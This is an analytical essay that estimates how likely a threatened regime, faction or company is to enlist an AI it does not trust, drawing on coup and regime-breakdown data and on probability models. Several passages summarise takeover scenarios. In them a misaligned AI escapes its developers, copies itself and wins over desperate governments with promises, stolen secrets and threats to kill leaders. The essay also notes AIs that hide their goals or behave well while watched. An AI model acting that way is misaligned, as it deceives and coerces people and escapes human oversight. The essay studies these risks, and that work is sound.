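# How likely is it that some government, faction or company facing ruin enlists an AI it does not trust?

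## What is being estimated, and why might an actor facing ruin turn to an AI it does not trust?

Governments, armed groups and companies sometimes expect to lose everything, such as when an army is closing in on the capital or a company has only a few weeks of cash left. People in that position often accept risks they would otherwise refuse. As AI systems become more capable, one such risk is giving an AI real power in exchange for its help, without good reason to think it will stay loyal. AI safety researchers have discussed such bargains since at least 2016.

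The quantity to estimate is the chance that, within a decade or a few decades, at least one actor facing ruin enlists an AI it does not trust. Any particular ruler or company is unlikely to do so. Most have no AI strong enough to save them, and many of those that did would probably still refuse. But a great many actors face ruin over a decade or two, so a small chance for each can add up to a considerable chance that at least one does it.

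The answer depends a good deal on how its terms are defined. An *actor facing ruin*, or threatened actor, is a ruler, regime, state, armed group or company that expects soon to cease to exist, or whose leaders expect to lose power, liberty or life. The definition includes the leaders' own prospects because leaders make the decisions, and a coup can send a president to prison while leaving the country intact. Read literally, it also covers a prime minister who is about to lose an election and return safely to private life, but the cases of most interest are those where losing has worse consequences.

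An *untrusted AI* is an AI system whose user has no good grounds to believe that it will keep serving the user's aims once it has power. The definition depends on the user's evidence, so a system that would have served faithfully to the end is still untrusted if nobody could have known that beforehand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why such grounds are hard to find at present. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results. This shapes what the system does but leaves them largely ignorant of why it does it, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. The leading systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Well-staffed laboratories struggle with these problems, and a besieged general staff with a downloaded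 copy of an AI is unlikely to do better.

An actor *enlists* an AI when it gives the AI real power (weapons, computers, money, authority) in return for help against rivals. A junta with rebels two days from the capital does this if it hands an AI control of its drones, communications and remaining money because the AI has offered to hold the city and the junta has no better option. A finance ministry that uses a chatbot to draft the budget speech is not enlisting it, even if the ministry is about to be destroyed. For cases in between, it helps to ask whether the humans could take the power back without the AI's cooperation.

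The estimate also excludes plots in which leaders seize power with an AI that demonstrably obeys them, which are the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). But Forethought warns that secret loyalties in a military AI could be very difficult to detect, and points to experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A plotter may sincerely believe, without good grounds, that his AI obeys him, and the estimate includes such cases.

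### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for a desperate leader's choice of a risky option with a poor average result because it offers the only chance of survival. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed this behaviour in leaders who take their countries into foreign conflicts. The public knows much less than the leader about whether a given war is wise, so it judges the decision by the result and removes leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also leads a leader who is losing to fight on when a well-informed public would have ended the war, because he would lose office if he stopped.

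Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 points and losing it at 0, and will certainly fall if he does nothing. Surrender is then worth 0 to him. He also has a desperate option that saves him one time in ten and otherwise ends in disaster. If the disaster leaves him personally no worse off than surrender would, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 points to him, so he prefers it to surrender. But if the population would lose 10 points from surrender, 100 from the disaster and none from a successful gamble, then the gamble loses them 90 points on average, nine times as much as surrender. A secure ruler with a 95% chance of keeping office already has an expected 95 points, so he would reject the same gamble.

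The result depends heavily on the assumption that disaster would leave the ruler no worse off than surrender. If disaster is 20 points worse for him, the gamble is worth 10 − 18 = −8, so he should give up. He should gamble only if disaster is worse than surrender by no more than a little over 11 points, about a ninth of what staying in power is worth. Surrender is also the better choice if he is instead offered a comfortable exile worth 15 points.

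The comparison with AI is shaky here because the stakes differ. In Downs and Rocke's setting, the worst outcome for the leader is removal, which he expects anyway. An AI that betrays its patron might kill him, his family and a great many other people. A dictator who expects to be executed has less to lose from such a betrayal than one who can retire abroad, but presumably most dictators care whether their children live. How often real leaders take such gambles is an empirical question that arithmetic can't settle.

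*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies related reasoning to states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It models a race between two players in which the winner takes everything and a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, ruins both. Each player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. Since ruin would strike both players in either case, that loss cancels out of the comparison and leaves only the fear of coming second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which rational players deploy although the risk-adjusted result is negative, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger.

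The cancellation holds only if second place is worth roughly nothing and the rival is about to deploy anyway. The first condition is close to true for a regime facing imminent defeat, but the second usually isn't met. A militia losing a civil war has no particular reason to think the other side is about to hand its army to a dangerous AI, so the militia's own decision adds to the danger, and that added danger still counts against using the AI.

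*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a more comforting result, again for two states that can each keep to an agreement on AI or break it and race. If winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, breaking the agreement makes sense only for a state that is at least 74% sure of winning. That figure fits a scale on which the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, since 0.9 × 0.74 × 1.5 is almost exactly 1. But a regime that expects to fall if it does nothing would value doing nothing at less than 1. If it values doing nothing at 0.1, the confidence it needs drops from 74% to about 7%.

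That calculation flatters the gamble, because it scores defeat and catastrophe alike. Most governments would surely rather lose to other humans than see an AI kill everybody, and the more strongly they feel this, the higher the bar climbs again. They may not feel it as strongly as one would like. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War thought it better to be dead than Red. This is a prediction about powerful states with a lot to lose. (AI models have shown the pattern too: in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held back while it slowly lost ground and became far more willing to escalate once a deadline made defeat certain.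 That says little about human rulers.)

### When the AI makes the offer

A desperate ruler could seek out an AI, for instance by downloading an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and run without the developer's permission. In most published discussion, however, the AI approaches the ruler. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor lists ways a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might protect itself against shutdown. It could send its source code and directions for building it to foreign governments, ideally ones with "little to lose and a lot to gain". It would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second copy of it and gave it access to all their strategic resources.

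Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gave a fuller account in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, the great powers distrust one another and have hurried AI development, and a misaligned AI has escaped its developers' control and can copy itself elsewhere. If the United States and its allies are in the lead, the countries behind them have reason to fear being helpless within a few years, and should be willing to give a lot for the newest AI. So the AI contacts the leaders of a country on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as North Korea, or a lagging great power, such as China or Russia. It offers technology that would let the country catch up, and asks in return for physical infrastructure, including workers to build robots and server farms that the AI will control.

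Shulman grants that trust would be a problem. The AI could ease it by providing some things whose benefits the government can verify immediately. It could also point out that refusing would not remove the danger, because the leading powers will continue regardless, or another government or organisation will take the deal.

Patel did not find this convincing. He asked what government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a sound strategy. He could imagine an AI tricking someone by posing as a human group, such as a criminal gang that needs a server farm because Amazon won't rent it one. But he hoped that even China or Russia would turn down a Faustian bargain that the AI offered openly.

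"One might hope that," Shulman replied, and then listed ways the AI could win cooperation. It could say that it has no built-in hostility to humans and will treat its partners well afterwards, which would require little of it and is "not totally unbelievable". It might negotiate better than any human politician, using stolen secrets about the people it was negotiating with. It could also make threats, even telling an individual leader that he will die today unless he cooperates. If this government refuses, others may accept.

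That last argument does not require anyone to believe what the AI says about its intentions. A government only has to suspect that some rival is weaker or more reckless than itself. Tan's cancellation also depends on the assumption that somebody else will accept the AI's help anyway, which an isolated militia has no reason to make. Under that assumption, refusing no longer keeps a government safe and only deprives it of the help. The argument weakens if governments can be reasonably confident that the others will refuse.

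Patel has the stronger argument about the countries the two men named. China, Russia and North Korea have all quarrelled with the West, but being behind in AI is some way short of facing ruin, and a government with years ahead of it has time to be suspicious. His objection is much weaker for a regime with a month left, which could accept without being stupid if it had run out of alternatives. But such a regime also has less to offer, which is a problem for Shulman's scenario. An AI that wants server farms and robot factories gains little from a government that is losing control of its power stations. A good estimate has to account for the fact that the actors most likely to accept are, roughly, those with the least to offer.

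An AI could itself bring a leader to the point of ruin by threatening to assassinate him. He would not have appeared beforehand in any count of unstable regimes or losing armies, so any estimate based on historical rates of coups and defeats leaves him out and is to that extent too low.

### The quantities needed

The estimate breaks down into a few numbers:

1. How many actors face ruin during the period. Only those in trouble after a sufficiently strong AI exists should count, and a ruler who faces a coup and a lost war in the same year should count once.
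2. What share of them have *access*, meaning that they can obtain and run an AI strong enough to change the outcome of their struggle, and that the AI they can get is one they have no good grounds to trust. An actor that could get a reliable one would presumably prefer it.
3. What share of those would go through with it.

Multiplying these together gives the expected number of bargains, and a short formula turns the individual chances into the probability of at least one. The shares may well depend on each other. Rich states can get the best AI but seldom face collapse, and the regimes that collapse most often tend to be poor. Applying a worldwide average for AI access to those poorer regimes would make the estimate too high.

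No one seems to have published an estimate of the total. The nearest figures are for broader questions. In the 2023 interview, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover, by any route, at one in four or one in five depending on the day. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Neither is an estimate of how likely an AI is to bargain with desperate humans, and such a bargain could happen without leading to either outcome.

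The numbers therefore have to come from separate sources, most of them compiled for other purposes. The number of threatened actors is the easiest to estimate, because political scientists have counted coups, regime breakdowns and wars for decades, and company failures are well documented. Access to AI is harder to estimate because it changes with every new model release. The share who would gamble is the least certain, because there is no record of past bargains with powerful AIs, only of what cornered leaders have done with other dangerous allies and weapons.

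## How does a small chance for each actor become a large chance that one of them acts?

Suppose that 150 actors face ruin over the next decade, a number used only for illustration until later sections count the real ones. Suppose too that each has a 0.5% chance, or 1 in 200, of enlisting an untrusted AI, perhaps because one in ten could get a strong enough system and one in twenty of those would enlist it.

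To find the chance that at least one of them does it, it is easiest to start with the chance that nobody does. If the actors decide independently, meaning that one actor's choice is no guide to another's, their chances of refusing multiply. Two actors both refuse with probability 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99%. All 150 refuse with probability 0.995^150, which is only 47%. That leaves a 53% chance that somebody accepts. For N actors with a per-actor chance of p, the formula is:

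at-least-one probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p) (e ≈ 2.718), so the formula is approximately 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of bargains. Here Np is 150 × 0.005 = 0.75, and 1 − e^(−0.75) is again 53%. The approximation also works when the small chances differ between actors or change from year to year, with the sum of all the individual chances replacing Np.

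| Per-actor chance (p) | Expected number among 150 actors | At least one in a decade | At least one in three decades | Actors needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 14% | 36% | about 690 |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 53% | 90% | about 140 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 78% | 99% | about 70 |
| 2% | 3 | 95% | over 99.9% | about 35 |

The last column comes from setting e^(−Np) equal to one half, which gives N = 0.69/p. The three-decade column assumes that every decade brings another 150 threatened actors with the same p. If the chance of a decade without a bargain is 0.47, the chance of three in a row is 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47, or about 10%. Real decades will differ, if only because AI will probably be stronger and easier to obtain in the third than in the first.

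A twentyfold difference in p, the chance that any one actor does this, can move the chance that at least one does from unlikely to almost certain, and the evidence on p is poor enough that reasonable people could disagree by that much. If p is small enough, though, the overall chance stays low even with many actors. With 150 actors and a p of 0.001%, it would be about 0.15%.

### A precedent from the search for alien life

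The closest precedent for this calculation comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent aliens in a universe with so much room for them. Joshua Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every civilisation that becomes space-faring learns almost immediately to engineer its own genetic chemistry, and dies when some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everybody.

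John Sotos generalised Cooper's model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). In his model, a civilisation contains E entities, each with the same yearly chance P of triggering a catastrophe. It survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), which is the formula above with one trial per entity per year. The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. If 150 threatened actors each have a yearly chance of 0.05%, the median wait for a first bargain is a little over nine years, consistent with the 53% chance of one within ten years.

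Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to estimate the biotechnological side of the model. He estimated a median survival time for human civilisation of decades to centuries, even under optimistic assumptions about human behaviour. Since half the surviving civilisations die in each median period, only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 periods.

The model assumes that the entities act independently, that E and P stay constant, and that everything ends at the first trigger. The last assumption is reasonable for a pathogen that kills everyone, but an AI bargain could fail quietly or ruin only one country, leaving many other rulers to consider what they had seen.

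Constant rates are also doubtful. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) objects that dangerous technologies get cheaper, so more people can use them every year. With 100 groups and a constant yearly risk of 0.001% each, the chance of catastrophe reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after 3,000 years. But if the number of groups starts at one and grows by about 65% a year, the chance under their formula rises from roughly 5% to 99% in eight years.

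Their paper is an unfinished draft, with the authors' queries to each other still in the text. Its formula exaggerates the risk because it treats all the groups that exist at the end of the period as if they had been there from the beginning. Counting each year's groups separately delays the predicted catastrophe by about four years, but its probability still climbs from 5% to 95% in only about eight years.

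Such growth can't continue indefinitely for threatened actors. Wars and coups don't increase by 65% a year. The share of threatened actors with access to a strong AI could grow that fast for a while, but it can't exceed 100%. After that, the total depends on how many actors are threatened and how many of them are willing to enlist an AI they don't trust.

### Differences between actors, and doubts about all of them

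Independence is harder to defend than the other two assumptions, and dropping it can raise or lower the chance that at least one actor acts. Every row of the next table has 150 actors with an average chance of 0.5%, so the expected number of bargains is always 0.75.

| How the risk is arranged | At least one |
|---|---|
| One actor at 75%, the others at zero | 75% |
| Five actors at 15%, the others at zero | 56% |
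| All 150 at 0.5%, independently | 53% |
| A 50% chance that everyone is at 1%, otherwise everyone at zero | 39% |
| A 10% chance that everyone is at 5%, otherwise everyone at zero | 10% |
| A 0.5% chance that all 150 act, otherwise nobody | 0.5% |

The figures differ because the expected number of bargains is the chance of at least one multiplied by the average number when there are any. An expected 0.75 bargains therefore means a high chance of at least one if bargains tend to come singly, but it can mean a low chance if they come in bunches.

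Known differences between actors make several bargains in the same decade slightly less likely. If five reckless rulers carry the whole risk and the other 145 would never consider it, the chance that all five refuse is 0.85^5, or 44%, compared with 47% when everyone shares the risk equally. Hoeffding noted in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956) that the number of successes varies most when every trial has the same chance. Equal chances therefore make a decade with three bargains more likely, and also a decade with none. The difference is small, so an estimate of the chance of at least one bargain will be only a little too low if it assumes equal chances.

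Uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares has a much larger effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that cornered leaders in general are willing to deal with such an AI, which would make p 5% for each of them, and a 90% chance that practically none are. If they are willing, at least one of the 150 almost certainly acts, and on average seven or eight do. Otherwise nobody does, so the overall chance that anyone acts is about 10%. Adding more actors or waiting three decades would barely raise it, because nobody acts if p is zero.

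This holds only if the uncertainty is common to the whole group. If each actor separately had a one-in-thirty chance of being reckless, and each reckless actor had a 15% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts would be back at 53%.

The example with only two possible rates is crude. A smoother version gives p a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β, and whose mean is α/(α + β). If the actors decide independently once p is settled, the number who act follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and

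at-least-one probability = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. With the mean fixed at 0.5%, a large α stands for confidence that p is close to 0.5% and a small one for deep uncertainty. For 150 actors, α = 10 gives 52%, α = 1 gives 43% and α = 0.1 gives 19%. The smallest value puts even odds on p being below 0.003%, with the average held up by a small chance that p is several per cent.

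With α = 0.1, the correlation between any two actors' decisions is 1/(α + β + 1), a little under 5%. Nobody could detect a correlation that weak in a few dozen historical cases, yet it cuts the chance that at least one actor acts from 53% to 19%. Even an exact figure for the correlation wouldn't determine that chance. The example with a 10% chance of a 5% rate also has a correlation just under 5%, but the chance that at least one actor acts is only 10%.

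Banks trade a similar risk through first-to-default baskets, which are insurance contracts that pay out when the first of several borrowers defaults. GlobalCapital's *Sensitivity Of First-To-Default Baskets* works through an example with five borrowers, each of which costs 1% a year to insure alone. The price of a basket rises as borrowers are added and falls as their defaults become more correlated, because it is then more likely that either several borrowers default or none do. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one event can't be lower than the largest individual chance or higher than the sum of them all. For 150 actors at 0.5% each, those limits are 0.5% and 75%.

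Sotos remarks that any spread in P shortens a civilisation's survival. That is true if the spread consists of fixed differences between entities, although in the example with five reckless rulers the chance of getting through a decade falls only from 47% to 44%. But if the spread represents doubt about a P that all the entities share, it raises the chance of survival, from 47% to 90% in the 10%-or-nothing example. His figure of one survivor in 10^24 after 80 median periods also depends on there being no such doubt. If even one civilisation in a thousand had a P of practically zero, about one in a thousand would survive that long.

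Much of the uncertainty about AI bargains is shared across actors. If no AI that a desperate ruler can obtain is strong enough to reverse a lost war, that is true for nearly all such rulers at once. Several actors may also be dealing with copies of the same model, which would tend to make similar offers and fail in similar ways. And nobody knows how cornered leaders in general would respond to such an offer. Averaging all these possibilities into a single p and then applying 1 − (1 − p)^N gives an overall probability that is too high, perhaps several times too high. It is better to calculate the overall probability under each set of assumptions and then average the results, giving more weight to the likelier assumptions.

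Uncertainty about the number of actors lowers the total chance by less. If each actor has a 0.5% chance of acting, and there are equally likely to be 50 or 250 actors, the chance that at least one acts is 47%, compared with 53% if there are known to be 150.

### Would one bargain lead to another?

Actors also watch each other, so the outcome of a first bargain could affect how many follow. If an AI saved a doomed regime, other doomed regimes might want one too. If it destroyed the regime that enlisted it, they might reconsider. These reactions can't affect whether the first bargain happens, because there is no earlier case to react to.

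If each bargain leads to 0.25 copies on average, and those copies are copied at the same rate, then 0.75 expected unprompted bargains produce an expected total of 0.75/(1 − 0.25) = 1. If the first bargain instead goes so badly that nobody tries again, the expected total falls to 0.53. The chance of at least one bargain is 53% in both cases.

Copying does matter if we estimate p from how often similar things have happened before, because the historical count includes the copies. If a quarter of past cases were imitations, a measured rate of 0.5% implies an unprompted rate of only 0.375%, and the chance that at least one of 150 actors acts is 43%.

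Political scientists have looked for this kind of copying in coups, which resemble AI bargains in that a few people at the top make a dangerous and usually secret decision. Coups do come in clusters. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023), Africa had as many coup attempts in 2021 as in the preceding six years combined. But clusters don't prove that plotters copy each other. If coups are ten times as common in one region as in another, any coup there is ten times as likely to be followed soon by a second, even if plotters have no influence on each other.

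The early research didn't separate these explanations well. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) describes mixed results. A 1975 global study and later work on Africa found that coups spread, but a study of 106 years of Latin American history found that a coup in one country made coups in neighboring countries less likely.

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. They controlled for region and period, then ran nearly 1.2 million statistical models with different combinations of control variables, time windows and links between countries, such as shared borders, alliances and trade. Only about 2% of the models showed a significant positive effect, roughly what chance would produce. They did find that protests and transitions to democracy spread. Naunihal Singh reached a similar view of the recent African cases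 in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), arguing that countries already prone to coups happened to have them at about the same time.

Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, who study coups, disagreed in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (December 2025). They argue that plotters watch their contemporaries but wait until the rewards are clear and they have the means to act. Egypt's Free Officers overthrew their king in 1952, but their example became attractive only after their leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, rose to become a regional hero. The first successful imitation came in Iraq in 1958 and Libya's followed in 1969, so a statistical test for copies within three years would miss both.

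This complaint is fair for many of the tests, but less so for the work of Miller and colleagues, who tried windows of up to ten years, long enough to include Iraq but not Libya. The Free Officers seem a convincing case of imitation, but the average effect can still be close to zero despite a few such cases, especially when governments are watching too.

Governments watch coups in other countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recounts that within a day of the 2023 coup in Gabon, the president of neighbouring Cameroon reshuffled senior defence officials, and that Rwanda's president accepted the retirement of twelve generals on the day of the coup. The public may react too. Osaki and Shoji compared survey answers from before and after news of a coup in a neighbouring country, and found that people who had heard the news were more likely to support democracy. But opinion can move the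 other way over a longer period. allAfrica cites surveys in Benin in which support for army rule rose from under 11% in 2013 to one person in three.

The coup research gives some reason to expect shared conditions to matter more than imitation, but it may understate how much rulers would learn from the first bargain with an AI. Miller and colleagues think coups fail to spread partly because officers already know how to seize power and have little to learn from abroad. Nobody knows whether an AI can rescue a losing army or what it would do afterwards, so rulers would learn far more from a first case than from another coup. They might also learn the wrong lesson, since an AI that planned to betray its patron would have good reason to behave well while others were deciding whether to enlist one.

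A visible disaster would presumably deter others. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller catastrophes tend to come before larger ones and may halt the dangerous technology in time, unless the number of dangerous actors grows so fast that several act at once. If such bargains happened about once a decade, there would be time to learn from the first one, provided that it left survivors and they found out what had happened, which a ruler who had handed his army to an AI might well conceal.

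### The unilateralist's curse

The formula also appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which describes groups in which any single member can go ahead with something that affects everyone. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and starts spraying.

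In the model, every agent wants what is best for everyone but judges it imperfectly. Each agent's estimate of the project's value is the true value, V*, plus a random error, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. An agent goes ahead with a harmful project only if its error is large enough to make the project look good. If the chance of this is p, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, when the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead is about 50%.

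A threatened ruler can judge the danger accurately and accept it anyway, because he also counts his own rescue. If the bargain is worth −1 to the world and he values his rescue at +1 on the same scale, he will go ahead whenever he estimates the bargain's value to the world at above −1, which happens half the time. With four such rulers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 94%. Mistakes still matter, because among equally desperate rulers, those who overrate the AI's loyalty are the most likely to accept.

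Some critics argue that the unilateralist's curse affects only irrational agents, an objection Bostrom and colleagues largely anticipated. Experienced bidders at an auction know that the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize, so they bid less than their own estimate. A rational altruist can reason similarly. Her decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, probably because they saw something wrong with the project, so she should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the estimated value at which an agent should act rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. But they doubt that real people can do such calculations.

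The problem shrinks but doesn't disappear when every actor reasons perfectly. Suppose fifteen altruists each form a private impression of a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each impression is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression acts on it, a bad project goes ahead 99% of the time. Now suppose they can't communicate, but each takes into account that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, which would be evidence against the project. In the equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, each acts on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. A bad project still goes ahead about 43% of the time, far more often than it would under a majority vote.

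All of this restrains a threatened ruler much less. The altruist can disregard the cases in which somebody else acts, because the project then goes ahead whatever she does, but the ruler can't, because another regime's bargain with the AI won't save his own. He learns something about the AI from other people's refusals, but if those people were safe in office, their refusals are a poor guide to what he stands to gain. Sharing information would help with rulers who are wrong about the AI. Stopping those who understand the danger would require giving them a better alternative, such as a comfortable exile, or preventing them from getting the AI.

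## How many rulers and regimes face overthrow in a typical decade?

To replace the illustrative 150 with a real count of threatened actors, we can start with rulers who face a coup or the fall of their regime. Rebels and invading armies also topple rulers, but we count those cases under wars.

### Two lists of coups

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is the longer of the two main lists. It has 1,161 entries from 1945 to early 2026. The plotters removed their target in 472 of them and tried but failed in 408. In the other 281, the plot came to light before anyone acted. That is about 109 coups and attempts per decade, or 143 including plots.

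The other list, compiled by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, is much shorter. In October 2023 it had 492 attempts since 1950, of which 245 had succeeded, according to VOA's *Coups in Africa*. That is about 67 attempts per decade. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* counts an attempt only if it is illegal and open, aims to remove the country's chief executive, and comes from the armed forces or others inside the state. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as having failed.

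Powell and Thyne collected possible coups from fourteen earlier sources and rejected about 810 of the 1,259 that needed closer checking. For 171 they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 involved no open attempt to take power, 153 were insurgent attacks, and 52 were self-coups, in which a ruler illegally extends his own powers. They left out plots because these are hard to verify and governments have reasons to invent them. In October 2000, for instance, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether the officers would have acted.

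The Cline Center accepts many such cases. Its definition, quoted in the draft Wikipedia article *List of coups and coup attempts*, covers any organised effort to remove a national leader suddenly and irregularly. This includes efforts by rebels and crowds, self-coups and forced resignations. In January 2025 the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

The effect is clearest over a short period. For 2011 to 2015, the older version of the Cline list in the Wikipedia draft has 31 entries: 12 successful coups, 12 failed coups and 7 plots. Powell and Thyne's total rose by 17 in those years. The Cline entries include the fall of Ukraine's president in February 2014 and the Libyan uprising that ended with Muammar Gaddafi's death. Powell and Thyne's rules exclude both because the protesters and rebels came from outside the state.

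Both men faced ruin, so the broad definition suits this report better in their cases. It is less useful for self-coups, which usually endanger a parliament more than a president, and for invented plots, which mainly endanger the people police arrest for them.

### The latest ten years

Coups have become much rarer, so long-run averages overstate the recent danger. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year in the early 2010s.

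Under the narrow definition, there have been roughly 23 coup attempts in the last ten years, counting from the start of 2016. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, a copy of their data up to 2015, lists 474 attempts. Subtracting those from the 492 recorded by October 2023 leaves 18. Since then, soldiers have seized power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and have tried and failed in Bolivia (2024), Benin (2025) and Niger (2026).

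A direct count gives 24 attempts: Turkey, Zimbabwe, Gabon and Sudan before 2020, 14 in Africa between 2020 and October 2023, Myanmar in 2021, and the five attempts since. This is a check on the subtraction, which could be wrong if the compilers deleted old events while adding new ones. Either total works out to about 22 attempts per decade, a third of the long-run average. These numbers could soon change, because Powell has entered the Niger attempt provisionally and announced substantial revisions to the data.

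In Africa the decline has reversed. Powell and Thyne count around 40 African coup attempts in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, 22 in the 2000s and 17 in the 2010s, but 14 from 2020 to October 2023 alone. Attempts have also become more likely to succeed, with nine of those 14 succeeding compared with eight of the 22 in the 2000s. From 2020 to December 2025, allAfrica counts eleven successful takeovers: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Chad, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau.

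Most countries that have coups are poor. Powell told VOA that coups had become "increasingly limited to the poorest countries in the world". Of the seven African countries where soldiers took power between 2020 and 2023, only Sudan had an economy larger than $22 billion in 2022. Such governments have little money to spend on an AI and little to offer it.

Including plots raises the recent figure to about 180 per decade, eight times the narrow figure. Four yearly updates of the Cline list, from 2023 to 2026, added 73 new events (6, 19, 28 and 20), or about 18 a year, not counting those taken from other researchers' lists. Some of the 73 may be older events that the researchers had previously missed. The older version of the list has only 47 entries for the 2010s, of which 11 are plots.

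### Regimes, leaders and states

Coups are only one way for a regime to end. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) defines a regime as the rules essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. A regime breaks down when those rules collapse or change substantially. The paper's dataset, which has since grown to more than 2,000 regimes, covers 197 countries, colonies and other territories from 1789 to 2016.

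In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, the same researchers estimate that coups and foreign interventions ended roughly 50% of regimes, and popular revolts only 5%. Many others ended through changes that those in power helped guide, such as France's move to the Fifth Republic under Charles de Gaulle. When Djuve and colleagues assign one main cause to each regime's end, guided change other than liberalisation is the most common, just ahead of military coups. Guided liberalisation and wars between states come next. Self-coups, civil wars and assassinations are each less common than popular revolts.

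Regime breakdowns come in waves. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of existing regimes broke down each year. In 1848, the year of revolutions, about 20% did, and the years just after each world war came close to that. Breakdowns have been relatively infrequent since 1995, but long quiet spells have ended before. Military coups, for example, were almost absent in the 1860s and increased again a decade later. Slow or negative economic growth makes breakdown more likely, so a decade with a deep global depression could have far more threatened regimes than the last one did.

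If regimes now end at about the rate they did in the calm decades before 1914, 18 to 90 of the world's roughly 180 regimes would end each decade. Coups and foreign interventions would account for perhaps 9 to 45 of them.

The total also depends on how large a change must be to count as a new regime. For Iran, Djuve and colleagues record breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941, the coup of 1953, the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the founding of the Islamic Republic that April. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, treat 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Across the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods.

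Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. If about 60 were still in power at the end, 220 had fallen, or about 34 per decade. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, which suggests that some 17 dictatorships per decade lost power to a rival one. This only roughly approximates the number that ended violently, which matters more here. A dictator overthrown by another can probably expect less mercy than one who agrees to elections. But some military rulers give way to others without a fight, and a firing squad shot Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 although elections followed within months.

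Archigos, a dataset of national leaders since 1875, tracks individual rulers instead of regimes. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis on coups and self-coups, counts about 145 irregular exits in Archigos from 1945 to 2015, or about 20 per decade. More than half were through coups. The count is hard to reconcile with the 227 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list by 2010, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

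State collapse is the most extreme outcome. According to GSDRC's *State Failure Task Force Report*, the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force (originally the State Failure Task Force) distinguished revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, mass killings by states, and "adverse regime changes". Adverse regime changes are abrupt shifts in how a country is governed. They include state collapse, but also severe instability among elites and moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule. To separate these, the task force's *Problem Set Codebook* (2018) uses a four-point scale for how far state authority failed.

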